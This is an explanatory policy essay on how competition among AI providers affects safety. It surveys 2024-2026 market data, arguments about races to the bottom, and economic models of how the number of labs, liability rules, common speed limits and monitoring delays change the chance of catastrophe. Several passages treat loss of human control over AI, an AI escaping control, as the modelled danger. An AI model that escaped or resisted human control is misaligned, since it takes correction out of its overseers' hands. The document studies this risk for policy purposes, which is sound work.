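# Competition among AI providers, safety risk, and rules that hold every provider accountable

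## Competition, safety and the two positions

Companies that build general-purpose AI models and sell access to them compete for customers, engineers and the technical lead. People who study AI policy disagree about how this competition affects safety. Some think a company with close rivals will test less and release sooner than it otherwise would. Others think the public is better off with several suppliers than with one or two, provided the law sets safety standards and somebody enforces them.

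A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, directly or inside products. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Some providers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. The others keep the parameters private and sell access to their models, which are called closed models.

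### What "competition" can mean

The word "competition" covers several things that don't always change together. Two are the number of providers and how close they are in capability, since ten providers put little pressure on a leader that is two years ahead. Others are how easily customers can switch and how much extra market share or profit a firm earns by releasing before its rivals, which economists call the first-mover advantage.

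The AI market of November 2024 shows that a company can keep its lead in users and revenue even when rival models are about as good. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics paper on the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 labs whose models had passed the original GPT-4, an OpenAI model that had been well ahead of all others a year earlier. The top two models were so close that users comparing their answers would prefer the leader's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had also cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. It still led clearly in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its early start. Customers are slow to switch, partly because a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for two services at once.

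The general value of an early start is less clear. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, list the usual sources of the advantage: patents and trade secrets, customers who find switching inconvenient, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. They also acknowledge that the advantage may not exist. A latecomer can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to decide, and some business research finds that late entrants often do better.

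### The market in late 2026

The leading AI models score close together, and their order changes from month to month. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent score of general capability, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 points according to a Google launch slide described by the programmer Simon Willison. The same slide gives a sibling model, Gemini 4 Neon, 61 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored between Neon and Claude Fable 5.2.

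In early September Google's best model ranked tenth, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that many people in the industry doubted Google could catch up. By 30 September Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the index, ranked Google among the top three labs again. In the same week OpenAI replaced its GPT-6 Sol model after seven days. Providers also compete on price. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found two rivals' models within one and three points of the leading model, at roughly a third of its cost per task.

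Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap seems to be closing. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. HeadTopics reported, in Japanese, a later calculation by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. He found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

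Revenue is much less evenly spread than capability. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that closed providers took 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025. Eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight. The figures are a year apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that customers use the cheap models heavily and still pay closed providers for the work they care most about. Not everyone with an internet connection can run an open-weight model. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes, and the suggested set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips.

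In late 2026, several firms appear to be competing closely on capability. This may not last, because the cost of training pushes towards fewer providers.

### Which harms are at issue

An accident happens when a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Misuse happens when the model works as designed but someone uses it to cause harm. Loss of control, a more extreme worry, would mean that people could no longer correct or stop a system. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the paper on market structure, describes its most extreme form as "the sidelining of humans in decision-making about humanity's future".

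Dependence causes a different kind of harm. Vipra and Korinek point out that if thousands of businesses build on one model, any bias or error in it passes into everything built on top, an attacker who tampers with its training data reaches all those businesses at once, and the provider can ruin a customer by cutting off access. The damage is large because so many people rely on the same model, even if that model is no worse than its competitors.

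A new AI provider is another possible source of accidents and misuse, but it also gives customers an alternative when another supplier fails. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe from a single very capable model may therefore oppose a new provider that someone who mainly fears an economy dependent on one company's product would welcome. Much of the disagreement about competition and safety is over which of these harms is larger.

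Much of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. A failure would have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' owners. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that decision-makers don't consider because it falls on other people.

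### The case that rivalry erodes safety

Askell and colleagues grant that companies normally have good reasons to sell safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, regulators issue fines, and courts hold companies liable for the harm they cause. They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and even its developers have trouble measuring how risky it is. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company owns, so a company has little reason to consider the part it could never pay.

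Competition adds to the pressure to cut safety work. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are about the same as if none had, but every system is riskier. This race to the bottom leaves all the companies worse off. They may see it coming and dislike it, yet be unable to stop, because any company that holds back alone falls behind.

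Askell and colleagues make this argument more cautiously than people who cite them tend to. They describe it as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they leave open whether AI development fits that description. In their view, companies can all maintain an acceptable level of safety and keep competing on everything else. Drug companies also race to market, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept.

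### The case for having both

The central claim of the Brookings commentary *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) is that "competition and safety should not be mutually exclusive." The commentary appeared while US antitrust agencies were investigating deals among AI companies. It treats concentration as a danger in itself, since a handful of firms control the frontier models and depend on cloud and chip markets that are already concentrated. It also warns of a race to the bottom, but attributes this to the absence of uniform, enforceable standards, which lets some firms cut corners while everyone else suffers the consequences.

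The remedy is then a safety requirement that binds every provider at once. One firm's restraint isn't enough, and neither is a voluntary code, which nobody enforces and which is only as effective as its least careful member. Brookings proposes that companies and civil society groups write the standards under government supervision, that the market reward firms for going beyond them, and that overseers check compliance and impose penalties. This would make providers accountable in a fairly strict sense, because each would owe a defined duty, outsiders could check whether it was met, and a breach would have consequences.

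Vipra and Korinek reach a similar conclusion through economics. They accept that rivalry can lead developers to skimp on safety research, and even say that a monopoly under one responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition. But they also distrust concentration, because monopoly profits can pay for faster progress towards more dangerous models, and a very large firm has the motive and the means to shape the rules that govern it to its own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. They propose that governments keep the market contestable, meaning that newcomers can realistically enter and challenge the leaders, and hold the most capable models to quality and safety standards, much as they do with public utilities. They don't want regulators to pick the number of firms.

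A year later, with the market now fiercely competitive, Korinek and Vipra sounded less comfortable. They warned that attempts to increase competition "may squarely collide" with safety regulation. Their example is open-weight release, which is excellent for competition but stops being an option if the models pose severe risks. They write that if AI becomes dangerous enough, the benefits of a competitive market may have to give way. This concession is conditional, but it means that competition and safety support each other only up to some level of danger.

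Both sides want rules that cover every provider. They disagree mostly about whether good rules will arrive in time. Askell and colleagues worried that regulators would know too little and move too slowly, and that companies could relocate to escape them. Brookings calls enforceable standards "a well-paved pathway" and points to bodies such as FINRA, an industry organisation that regulates parts of US finance under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. If Brookings is right, another close competitor does little harm to safety, but if the earlier worry is right, each one adds competitive pressure that no rules restrain.

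### A game with two firms

A small worked example makes the pressure easier to see. The numbers are invented.

Two firms share a market worth 100. Each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast firm takes 80 and the careful one 20. Each fast firm also adds a 10% chance of an accident, which would cost each firm 100 and outsiders 300. On average, each fast firm costs itself 10, its rival 10 and outsiders 30.

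| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50, outsiders 0 | A 10, B 70, outsiders −30 |
| **A is fast** | A 70, B 10, outsiders −30 | A 30, B 30, outsiders −60 |

If B is careful, A earns 50 by being careful and 70 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 10 by being careful and 30 by being fast. A therefore earns 20 more by being fast, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each by both being careful. Outsiders carry an expected loss of 60, which brings the market's total value to zero, compared with 100 when both firms are careful.

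A firm that goes fast gains 30 in sales and bears 10 in expected accident costs, for a net gain of 20. The total expected cost of accidents is 50, so the firm bears a fifth of the cost it creates.

Trust doesn't help with these payoffs. Askell and colleagues model the choice by weighing each outcome by how likely the rival is to cooperate, and they count higher trust among the things that make cooperation easier. But here speed gives A 20 more than care, whatever probability A assigns to B's cooperation. Even if A fully believed B's promise, it would do better by breaking its own. Trust starts to matter only once the payoffs make care the best response to a careful rival.

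The result depends on the assumption that a fast firm wins 80 of the market against a careful one. If it won only 55, it would gain 5 in sales but lose 10 in accident risk, so it would do better by being careful whatever its rival did. The break-even share is 60. A penalty of more than 20 for going fast would also make being careful the better choice. Much therefore depends on how much a short lead is worth to an AI provider, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google went from tenth place to the top of the index in about two months, which suggests that a firm can recover from falling behind. But one company replaced its own model after seven days, which suggests that it doubted it could recover so easily.

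The game also happens only once, while real companies compete repeatedly. A firm that cuts corners this year can expect its rivals to do the same next year, and the fear of that can keep all of them careful. Askell and colleagues think one-round games make the outlook seem too bleak for this reason. They also note three things these games leave out: companies can be more or less careful, a company can underinvest in safety without meaning to, and its rivals may not be able to tell. The last of these weakens the case for optimism, because a firm can't retaliate against a shortcut it never sees.

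## Why more rivals can mean faster and riskier development

The worked example always had two firms, and each could only be careful or fast. Real providers decide how much to spend on safety and how much on speed, and the number of providers changes. In most economic models that include both features, an extra rival makes every firm hurry more.

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety.

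### One pool of resources, split more ways

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which slows it down but makes a catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) less likely once AGI exists.

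If one firm owned all the industry's resources, it might still hurry to earn profits early, but it would have no rival to beat. If five firms each held a fifth of the same resources, each would gain by getting ahead of the other four, so each would move some of its share from safety to speed. AGI would then arrive sooner, and doom would be more likely when it did, even though the industry had no more engineers or chips than before.

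In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 50 if doom occurs, including any that has dropped out. With two firms and a 10% chance of doom, each expects to gain 45 from the prize and lose 5 to doom, for a net gain of 40. With ten firms and a 40% chance of doom, each expects to gain only 6 and lose 20, for a net loss of 14. A firm that quits gives up the 6, and even if its exit lowered the chance of doom to 39%, it would still expect to lose 19.5. All ten firms would be better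 off if nobody built AGI, but none of them gains by quitting alone.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes doom less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more likely when there are more. UChicago Harris explains the drop in risk by saying that better-funded developers can work on safety alongside capability. The rest of the explanation is probably what a firm has to lose. If AGI is worth having on average, extra resources bring a good outcome closer, so a place in the race is worth more and a firm has more reason to make its win safe. If AGI is a loss on average, extra resources bring the loss closer for everybody. A firm can then improve only its own chance of winning, so it puts the extra resources into speed.

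Limiting access to computing power, which many people propose as a way to slow AI down, should lower the risk in a crowded field but could raise it when there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can help, even though it adds a competitor, because private firms become more careful in response. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly has a similar effect on its rivals.

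### A model of the last stretch

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race among frontier labs. Each lab has its own compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), so the industry's total grows when another lab enters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumed the opposite.

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. In the baseline, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The safety share is fixed, so a lab chooses only how to divide the other 95% between capability research and customers.

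A lab that halves the share of its compute spent on research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. The delay is this short because the lab's compute doubles every six months regardless, and because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress.

Gan models the danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI as a hazard, the monthly rate at which the catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. The hazard comes partly from using an AI model of a given capability and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Knowledge from safety research lowers both parts. One year of this research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

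Over 18 months at full speed, the monthly hazards add up to about 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months or so, when capability grows fastest.

A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. At the baseline speed V is 8.3%, so an extra month lowers total hazard by about 0.083 from 1.39.

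Labs also compete for a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, or by 2.5 over a full year. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. Every surviving lab keeps its business whether or not it wins, and the prize is worth three times as much as that business. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the prize and every lab's business.

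### When a lab accepts one more month

Suppose three labs are equally likely to win a prize, and one of them is deciding whether to finish a month earlier. Getting its money a month sooner would be worth 0.25% of its expected payoff at a discount rate of 3% a year. Finishing earlier would also raise its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth another 2.5% because the prize is one and a half times the lab's expected payoff. In total, the month is worth 2.75% of the lab's expected payoff.

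If all three labs delayed by a month, total hazard would fall by V. If only one delayed, it would fall by a third of V. That delay would also make the other two labs safer, but the lab making the decision counts only the benefit to itself. It therefore accepts the delay only if a third of V is at least the 2.75% it would gain by not delaying, which means V must be at least about 8.3%.

For any number of labs, racing labs settle at the speed where

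V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and it is 0.075. π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own at the end, which is one half in the baseline. The right-hand side is a hurdle that the value of a month has to clear before a lab agrees to wait. With three labs it has three parts:

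- 0.25% because money now is worth more than money later
- 0.50% because each lab counts only its own third of the benefit of delay
- 7.5% because a lab that waits loses ground in the contest for the prize

A common rule removes the last two parts. If every lab has to use the same research share, all three delay together and none gains or loses its place by waiting. The labs would then accept any month of delay that lowers total hazard by at least 0.25%, whereas racing labs require a reduction 33 times as large. Racing labs refuse many months of delay that they would all accept if they could decide together.

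Gan chooses the common rule that maximises the labs' combined payoff. That payoff excludes losses to everyone else, which would favour going slower still, and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would favour going faster.

### Two, three and four labs

If the prize stays the same size, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. An extra lab gives every other lab one more rival to take the prize from, and each lab takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

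| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

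The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because some of these results are too extreme to take literally. Four labs put all their compute except the 5% for safety into research and serve no customers, which no company that depends on revenue could do. This happens because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period.

The common rule is also extreme. Its research share of 0.06% is close to a complete pause, and the labs finish after 69 months only because their compute has grown nearly 3,000-fold by then. Most of the safety gain requires waiting almost six years. If the rule can add no more than one year, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 47%.

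### Restraint, safety quotas and shared findings

One careful lab can reduce the risk much less than a common rule can. Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set. Its two rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35%, probably because a lab so far behind is hardly a competitor any more. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs.

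Milder restraint by one lab achieves about the same share of what a common rule would. A lab that cuts its research to 10% on its own gets 30% of what a common rule at 10% would achieve. This supports the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals may slow down in response to a cautious firm, but suggests that the response is fairly weak.

Requiring labs to put more compute into safety helps more, though they offset some of the gain by speeding up. If every lab has to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The drop is limited partly because safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so five times the compute produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all the compute they have left, because the takeoff period has become less dangerous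 and a month of delay now reduces the risk by less. If they had kept their research share at 50%, the chance would be roughly 46% under Gan's equations, so the extra speed adds about eight percentage points.

Combining the same safety quota with a common rule on speed gives a chance of 4.1%. In this model, a safety floor without a rule on speed is still worth having, but most of the racing problem remains. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

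If every lab immediately published its capability findings, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Publication would also correct how each lab counts the danger. A lab's research would bring arrival forward for everyone, by a third as much as before, and would add a third of the industry's danger. Gain and danger would shrink in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh them as a common rule does and slow to the same pace.

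Real publication would fall short of this because any delay before a lab publishes gives it a head start, and labs can keep some of their research private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out misuse, since its only danger comes from AI that escapes human control. Korinek and Vipra worried about AI models that are too dangerous to release openly, and Gan's result does not address that worry.

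### How much depends on the inputs

The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says these figures aren't estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the real risk. Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions, such as the prize making up half of what the labs stand to own.

The most important number, the 7.5% for the contest, is also inferred rather than measured. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, then works out how much a head start must matter for them to do that. The 7.5% is the part of the hurdle left over after impatience and shared danger, which add up to 0.75% a month. The calculation shows that those two alone can't explain such fast racing when a month of delay is worth 8.3%, but not that a head start matters that much to real labs.

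These results depend heavily on how much a head start matters. If it matters half as much, three labs put 8% of their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it matters twice as much, they reach the 95% ceiling on that share and the chance is 81%. Market evidence on the value of a short lead is mixed enough that either is possible.

The share of the gap between racing and a common rule that is due to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first and leaves each lab counting only its own third of the danger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of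 the danger behaves as if every private reason to hurry were three times as strong, and the prize is the biggest of those reasons. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

The contest matters less when the assumed danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A month of delay is then worth only 1.7%, and the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest's average share of that gap falls to 44%, so the larger part comes from each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. Below a chance of about 12%, impatience and shared danger are enough to push labs past the 50% research share without the prize.

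This matters because many experts would choose a low number. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't cover a full-speed race through the takeoff period, and Gan argues that the figure for such a race should be higher. But at 10%, the danger is smaller and the model gives a weaker case for blaming it on competition for the prize.

The case for slowing down also depends on safety research producing results. If labs learned nothing from a month of it, delay would only keep them at each dangerous level for longer, and a rule that applied to all of them wouldn't slow them at all.

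### When an extra rival adds less pressure

In Gan's main version, the labs divide a fixed amount of danger between them at any given speed, so each newcomer shrinks everybody's share. One could equally assume that each lab is a separate project that brings its own fixed danger. Each newcomer then spreads the prize over more labs without reducing anyone's danger. The hurdle is about 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so labs slow down slightly once there are more than three. Total danger still rises with every lab from one to five, because each one adds its own chance of catastrophe.

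*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) contains a similar result, published a year before the paper on the AGI race, which Polborn co-wrote. In the paper's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe occurs if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The risk therefore depends only on the most reckless player. A player who is more careful than that loses ground without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally reckless.

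A single developer is safer than two, but two are less safe than three or more, because a small loosening of safety standards is less likely to decide who wins when there are many players. The gain in winning chances from a slight loosening is proportional to 1/4 with two equal players, 2/9 with three, and 4/25 with five.

Polborn's result requires that winning be worth fairly little compared with what the player would lose in a catastrophe. Under the formula, two players are the worst case as long as winning is worth less than that loss. If winning is worth eight times as much as the loss, the worst case is four. The condition seems reasonable for someone who fears extinction, but less so for a company that weighs only its own money, since it can't lose more than it owns and may hope to win far more.

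Armstrong and colleagues found another exception in their early model. When nobody knows how capable any team is, or when everybody knows, each extra team adds danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the result depends on how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. An extra team helps mostly where the danger is already small. For example, if teams mind a rival's success half as much as a disaster and skill counts for little, the formula gives a disaster risk of 56% with two teams and 72% with five. If skill counts six times as much, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

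Fear of a shared catastrophe can also slow a race, even without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the danger of getting ahead of safety knowledge is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or hold back. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down.

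*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which two firms each decide when to stop development permanently. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of capability. Competition never makes them stop earlier than a monopolist would, and it may lead them to develop further.

This differs from Gan's result, in which labs race even when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff period and can't change it in response to rivals. A lab that slows down in that model can't offer to stay slow as long as the others do, or speed up again to punish a lab that doesn't.

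## How providers respond to what rivals do

Unlike the labs in Gan's model, real companies can see what a rival has released, guess what it is training, and adjust their own schedules. Several papers from 2026 include these responses in their models. The firms in them may hurry or hold back, depending on what they can see and how soon they see it.

### Release now or test first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms whose AI models are ready for release but may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can either release its model or test it privately. If a firm releases its model, everyone learns whether it is safe, and if it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that tests can release its model in the second period if the tests find no fault. The tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they may miss a fault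 in an unsafe one.

A firm that releases a safe model while its rival waits keeps more than half of the market afterwards. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to switching costs, user data that improves the model, and AI tools that speed up the developer's own research. The two models may also share faults because their developers built them in similar ways.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm with the market to itself earns 100 a period. An unsafe release costs 100 in liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the tests are perfect. A firm that releases a safe model alone in the first period keeps 80% of the market in the second. Firms that release together split the market, and each pays half as much if its model is unsafe. Expected profits are then:

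| | Unrelated faults | Identical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 34.9 each | 22.5 each |
| One releases early | 31.0 for the early firm, 28.8 for the other | 26.0 for the early firm, 9.0 for the other |
| Both release early | 29.9 each | 17.5 each |

When the faults are identical, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release early and earn 17.5 instead of the 22.5 they would earn if both waited. They also learn nothing extra by releasing early, because the tests would have found any fault.

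When the faults are unrelated, a firm benefits from releasing early only if its rival does too. Both firms may wait, or both may release early because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.

The head start is worth more when rival models share faults. If the faults are unrelated, a firm with a safe model may get the whole market because its rival's model fails. With identical faults, the rival's model is safe whenever the firm's is, so a firm with a safe model always faces a competitor.

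Shared faults can also make firms too slow to release. If private tests are weak, a rival's release is the best test available, and a firm that waits can learn from it for free. Each firm may then hold back, hoping the other will release first. Sometimes neither releases, although together they would earn more if at least one did.

Which mistake is possible depends on how likely a model is to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues work this out for the case where liability equals profit and both periods count equally. Below a 50% chance, an early release is profitable on average even in the first period, so two firms acting as one would release at once. If an early firm keeps 80% of the market, their formulas give these ranges:

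- From 50% to about 62%, firms may race to the bottom.
- From about 62% to 73%, too few firms may release early.
- Above 73%, nobody releases early, and firms acting together would make the same choice.

In the first two ranges, the mistake occurs only for some combinations of test quality and shared faults. The ranges also assume that firms settle on the better outcome when two are possible. If they don't, a race driven by fear of missing out can happen in the middle range too. The percentages look high because liability is so low. If liability were nine times profit, early release would become unprofitable in the first period at a 10% chance of a fault.

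Better testing doesn't necessarily end the race. Even with the perfect tests in the table, the firms with identical faults race. Good tests make waiting the better choice for both firms together, but a firm that waits alone can still lose sales.

### The right liability and the wrong outcome

A firm that releases an unsafe model doesn't pay for all the harm, but a firm that releases a safe one doesn't collect all the benefit either. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm makes the choice society would want when

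outside harm ÷ liability = outside benefit ÷ profit

Outside harm is the damage that the firm doesn't pay for, and outside benefit is what customers gain beyond what the firm earns. Suppose a safe model earns the firm 100 and gives customers a further 300, while an unsafe one does 4,000 of damage. The right liability is 1,000, because the firm then pays for a quarter of the harm and receives a quarter of the benefit. This leaves an outside harm of 3,000. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some models that society would want released.

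The same rule aligns two firms with society if they decide together, but it doesn't stop them from racing when they decide separately. In the example with identical faults, suppose customers gain 200 for every 100 of profit and an unsafe model does 300 of harm. The liability of 100 then meets the condition exactly. Both firms still release, although waiting would be better for society and for the two firms jointly.

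Raising the liability to about 131 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. That is more than the condition allows, and when tests are imperfect it would also discourage some later releases that society would want. Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the first-mover advantage and making AI models less alike, for example by supporting open-weight models and giving academic researchers more computing power. If that isn't enough, they see a case for regulating releases directly.

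Their support for open-weight models fits awkwardly with the rest of the analysis, which assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model and prevent further harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Stopping when a rival can see it

In Choi and colleagues' model, each firm chooses between two dates, while in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm can permanently stop advancing the frontier at any moment. Advancing further raises a firm's profit at its rival's expense, but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Only advancing the frontier creates this risk, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

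At some level of capability, the percentage gain in profit from going a little further no longer exceeds the added chance of disaster. Past that point, each firm would stop if the other did, so development stays limited when firms see each other's decisions immediately. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. This argument assumes fast information and trust, and Fudenberg and Koh relax each assumption in turn.

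In the model's first case, news that one firm has stopped racing reaches its rival after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, though stopping remains an equilibrium too. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but late, because each would rather stop second.

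In the numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average, taking the model's unit of time as a year. Slow news is less damaging here than it sounds because racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, which gives a firm a strong reason to stop even if its rival is slow to notice. But with a danger that high, racing for a few months too long is serious.

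Next, each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Trust is the chance each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop at once or never stop. At high levels, two firms that are both willing to stop will probably do so. In the example, with an average delay of two years, the boundaries between these levels are about 9% and 17%. At 50% trust, two willing firms race forever at most about 4% of the time.

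So in this example, only deep distrust keeps the firms from stopping. Firms need less trust when the danger is greater, because each then has less to lose by stopping alone. If the chance of disaster in the first year is 45% instead of 63%, then by the same formulas each firm must think its rival is at least 38% likely to stop.

Faster monitoring can prolong a race between firms if it is not fast enough. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 years to learn that its rival has stopped, the two can still both stop on a date they expect each other to keep. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop, and every equilibrium is an endless race. Only when the delay is below about seven months is it worthwhile for a firm to stop first and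 rely on a willing rival to follow.

The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version in which dangerous models remain a threat after everyone has stopped. In that version, greater danger at every stage prolongs the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

### Slowing down while safety catches up

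In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Racing means going at top speed regardless, and pacing means advancing together exactly as fast as safety does.

The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster during a race compares with two cutoffs:

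(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. The factor 1 − g is the extra speed from racing.

If both firms race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β to its rival's. When the rate of disaster is below the lower cutoff, both firms do better if they both race than if they both pace, and they won't keep to a slower pace. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up the full α. Against a rival that never slows, this is worth doing only when the rate is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

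In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the disaster rate is 0.9. Each firm's payoff, measured against its initial profit, is 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up while the rival keeps racing.

Trust therefore helps here, unlike in the worked example with a careful and a fast firm. A firm that trusts its rival does best by keeping its word, because it expects that breaking it would start a race.

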